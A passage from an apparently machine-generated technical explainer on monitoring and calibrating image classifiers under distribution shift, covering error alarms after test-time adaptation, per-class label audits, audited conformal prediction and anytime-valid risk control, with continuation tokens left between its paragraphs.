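| The electric vans from earlier | 8.4% | 3.5% | 32.1% | 37% | 3.4% | No |

The glare violates the assumption, because 22% is more than 5% + 2%. The electric vans satisfy it easily, because they produce false negatives, and the assumption is easier to satisfy when the proxy misses more failures. The method's guarantee on false alarms still holds even though the sets miss 37% of the labels.

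Even when an alarm uses labels, its silence is only weak evidence that the risk is low. In the earlier example, the labelled alarm would typically stay silent for the first 800 labels even though the miss rate was 25%. To show that the risk is low, the operator needs an upper bound on it. If prediction sets fixed in advance miss at most 5 of 99 randomly chosen target images, the operator can conclude from an exact binomial calculation, with 90% confidence, that their miss rate is at most 10%.

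### When adaptation hides the mistakes

Adaptation can stop an uncertainty proxy from detecting errors. Suppose the monitor flags images with uncertainty above 0.40, and a Tent update halves the uncertainty of every image. With the same cut-off, the monitor would now flag only images whose uncertainty was above 0.80 before the update. The number of flags and the lower bound would both fall, even if the model made exactly the same mistakes.

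Schirmer and colleagues therefore choose a new cut-off after every update. They run the adapted model on the labelled source images and take the cut-off with the highest F1 score,

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts flagged errors, FP false positives and FN false negatives. In the example the new cut-off is 0.20, and the monitor flags the same images as before.

This works when the update affects the classifier's confidence similarly on source and target images. Suppose instead that the new road has a glare that never occurs on the old one, and that the update makes the classifier confident on every image with glare, including those it misclassifies. Its confidence on the source images doesn't change, so the cut-off stays the same. The monitor then flags none of the images with glare, and errors on them can't set off the alarm, however many there are.

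The alarm did better in a test of complete collapse. Schirmer and colleagues ran Tent with a very high learning rate until the model assigned every image to the same class, and the alarm sounded shortly afterwards. Re-thresholding on the labeled source images probably explains this, because the collapse affected those images too. A collapsed model with 1,000 classes gets nearly all of them wrong, so the threshold with the best F1 score flags almost everything.

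Uncertainty also failed as a proxy for error in methods that adapt only the last layer. These methods rescale that layer, which makes the uncertainties of different images nearly equal. Uncertainty then no longer separates errors from correct predictions, and the alarm did not go off under severe shifts. Replacing uncertainty with the distance between an image's features and the nearest class centre gave tighter bounds, but the operator would have to know in advance that uncertainty was unsuitable.

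### How many labels does each class need?

With target labels, the operator can also calibrate directly on the new road. The ordinary rule then gives its usual guarantee without a likelihood ratio or any assumption about the kind of shift. This guarantee holds only if the labelled images are a random sample of the new traffic and the road does not change again.

Guaranteeing coverage for every class takes more labels. The audit by Han and colleagues treats each of the K classes separately and allows each an error probability of δ/(2K). For a class with m labelled target images, it works as follows:

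1. Sort the scores of the true labels from low to high.
2. Find the smallest position k for which a binomial variable with m trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k with probability at most δ/(2K).
3. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold for that class. If no position qualifies, include the class in every prediction set.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every class then has coverage of at least 1 − α.

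The best chance of a finite threshold comes from taking the largest of the m scores. This is too low only if all m scores fall below the correct threshold, which happens with probability at most (1 − α)^m. The smallest useful sample is therefore

m = log(δ/(2K)) / log(1 − α), rounded up.

For α = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and K = 10, this is log(0.005)/log(0.9) = 50.3, so each class needs 51 labels and the whole audit needs 510. (For coverage alone, an error probability of δ/K would be enough, and the minimum would be 44.) The number per class grows slowly with K, but the total does not:

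| Classes | Labels per class | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 72 |
| 10 | 51 | 510 |
| 100 | 73 | 7,300 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 94,000 |

A finite threshold may still be much too cautious. With 51 labels in each of ten classes, the sets must cover every audit image in a class, and average coverage for that class is about 98%. With 200 labels per class, they are allowed to miss 9, and average coverage is 95%. With 1,000, it falls to about 92.4%, so the excess over 90% shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

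Han and colleagues prove that this rate is unavoidable. Bringing every threshold within ε of its ideal value requires on the order of ε⁻² log K labels per class, so halving ε takes four times as many. To prove the lower bound, they pair up the classes and give the two classes in each pair slightly different score distributions. The procedure must identify which class has which distribution. Its chance of getting a pair wrong falls exponentially in ε² times the number of labels per class, and it has to be right about all K/2 pairs at once, which adds the factor log K. The bound holds even with unlimited source labels and unlabelled target images.

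These numbers apply only if the operator can get a set number of labels for each class. To get 51 labelled images of a class that makes up 1% of vehicles, the operator would have to label about 5,100 images from ordinary traffic. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes that needed 91 labels each, with some classes ten times as common as others. When they drew 345 × 91 images at random, 59% of the thresholds were infinite.

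On recordings of 60 human actions by people who were not in the source data, the audit with δ = 0.05 needed 74 labels per class to produce finite thresholds. With 79 labels per class, its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class thresholds calibrated on the same labels, and with 149 they were 2.25 times as large. With only 19 target labels per class, ordinary class thresholds gave the weakest tenth of classes an average coverage of 75.7%, compared with 79.3% when the thresholds came from source labels. The target labels did better only above about 42 per class.

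### Learning where the model fails

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use target labels to learn which inputs the old model gets wrong. They split the labels at random into two blocks. They train an audit model on the first block to estimate the probability that the old model's top prediction is right. The audit model can use the input, the old model's confidence and entropy, or the old model's internal features. They then calibrate the prediction sets on the second block.

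With two classes, the audit model's estimate r replaces the old probabilities, so the top label gets r and the other label gets 1 − r. The old classifier gave the electric vans a probability of 0.995 for "lorry". If the audit model learns that such predictions are right only 5% of the time, "van" gets a probability of 0.95 and is almost certain to be in the set. QTC and ECP could not reorder the labels this way by moving a common threshold. Since the second block comes from the new road, average coverage is at least 1 − α even if the audit model is bad.

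A second version keeps the old scores but adjusts the threshold to the estimated reliability. It guarantees coverage separately for images with r above and below each of several values, such as 0.5 and 0.9. The guarantee concerns the audit model's groups, which may differ from the groups of images on which the old model is really unreliable. For a truly unreliable group, coverage can fall short by as much as

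(1 + α) · (share of all images that the audit model misplaces) / (share of images in the group).

If the group makes up 10% of the traffic and the audit model misplaces 2% of all images, the possible shortfall is 1.1 × 0.02/0.1, or 22 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues compared their methods with ordinary calibration, temperature scaling and a retrained model, all using the same target labels. The tests included simulated data and images of possible tumours, with 90% of the images from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another. All the methods reached 90% coverage on average, but ordinary calibration and temperature scaling fell well below that on inputs where the old model was unreliable. Retraining improved coverage on those inputs but made the sets needlessly large, especially with few labels. The audited sets were larger for hard inputs and stayed small for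 easy ones.

In the main tests, only a tenth of the target data had shifted, so most of the old model's predictions remained useful. The method also needs enough labels both to train an audit model and to calibrate afterwards. The experiments used at least 200 labels.

### Using each label once

An adapted classifier can replace the old model. Suppose the operator adapted it on unlabelled images, froze it, and then bought labels for a random sample of 600 later images. If the labels aren't needed to fit anything else, all 600 can be used for calibration. For α = 0.1, the prediction sets may then miss the true label for up to 59 of the 600 images.

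The operator may also want to train an audit model, fit a temperature, or decide whether adaptation helped at all. The same labels cannot then choose the threshold, as the earlier linear classifier with only 84.2% coverage showed. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the labels into three blocks when they have to choose between methods:

1. Train the audit model and the retrained model on the first block.
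2. Compare the resulting prediction sets on the second block and pick a method.
3. Calibrate the chosen method on the third block.

The operator can add the adapted classifier as another candidate. With 200 labels in each block, the final sets may miss at most 19 of the 200 labels in the last block. This 9.5% miss rate doesn't measure the classifier's quality, because calibration would have produced it for a useless classifier too. Checking the sets independently requires a fourth block or labels that arrive later.

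If the classifier keeps adapting to unlabelled images, the operator can re-score the third block after each update, using one of the valid designs described earlier. Re-scoring does not count as using the labels twice, because the updates do not use them.

### Labels that keep arriving

An operator who receives a few labels every day will want to recompute the threshold as the labels accumulate. A high-probability guarantee for one fixed sample size does not cover repeated recomputation. It may hold with 90% probability on each day, but over an unlimited period the miss rate will almost surely exceed α repeatedly.

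*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* gives a guarantee for all sample sizes at once. After n labels, it uses the smallest λ for which the empirical risk is at most α − γₙ. For losses between 0 and 1 and α of at most one half, the margin is

γₙ = 1.44 · √(α(1 − α) · hₙ / n), with hₙ = 2 log(1 + log₂(n/m)) + log(π² / (6δ)).

Here m is the number of labels at which γₙ first falls to α, which is 53 for α = δ = 0.1. With fewer labels, the rule uses the largest threshold, which may put every possible label in the prediction set. The table shows how many calibration images the sets may miss under each kind of guarantee.

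| Labels so far | Average guarantee | High-probability, one fixed sample size | High-probability, all sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 87 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 999 | 961 | 884 |

The margin shrinks at the rate √(log log n / n), and the paper proves that no fixed sequence of margins that shrinks faster can keep the miss rate within α forever. On ImageNet, slightly more labels were enough to make the sets as small as those allowed by the guarantee for a single sample size. The paper also gives a version for source labels with known likelihood ratios, but handling incorrect weights remains an open problem.

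The theorem covers one fixed model, and the paper leaves updates to future work. An operator who adapts the model only occasionally can still use the theorem by dividing δ among the versions, with δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on. Each version can be scored on all the labelled images collected so far, provided it learned only from unlabelled images independent of them. All the guarantees then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, but each new version needs a wider margin than the last.

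The labels must also come from a single distribution. If the road changes after 1,000 labels, the old ones will largely determine the threshold for a long time. The operator can use the same labels to detect such a change, by testing the set issued for each image against its label before using that label to update the threshold. Each threshold is then independent of the label that tests it, so a confidence sequence for the running risk remains valid. If the test detects a change, the operator has to discard the earlier labels and, with α = δ = 0.1, collect at least 53 new ones before the rule can again return anything smaller than its largest sets.
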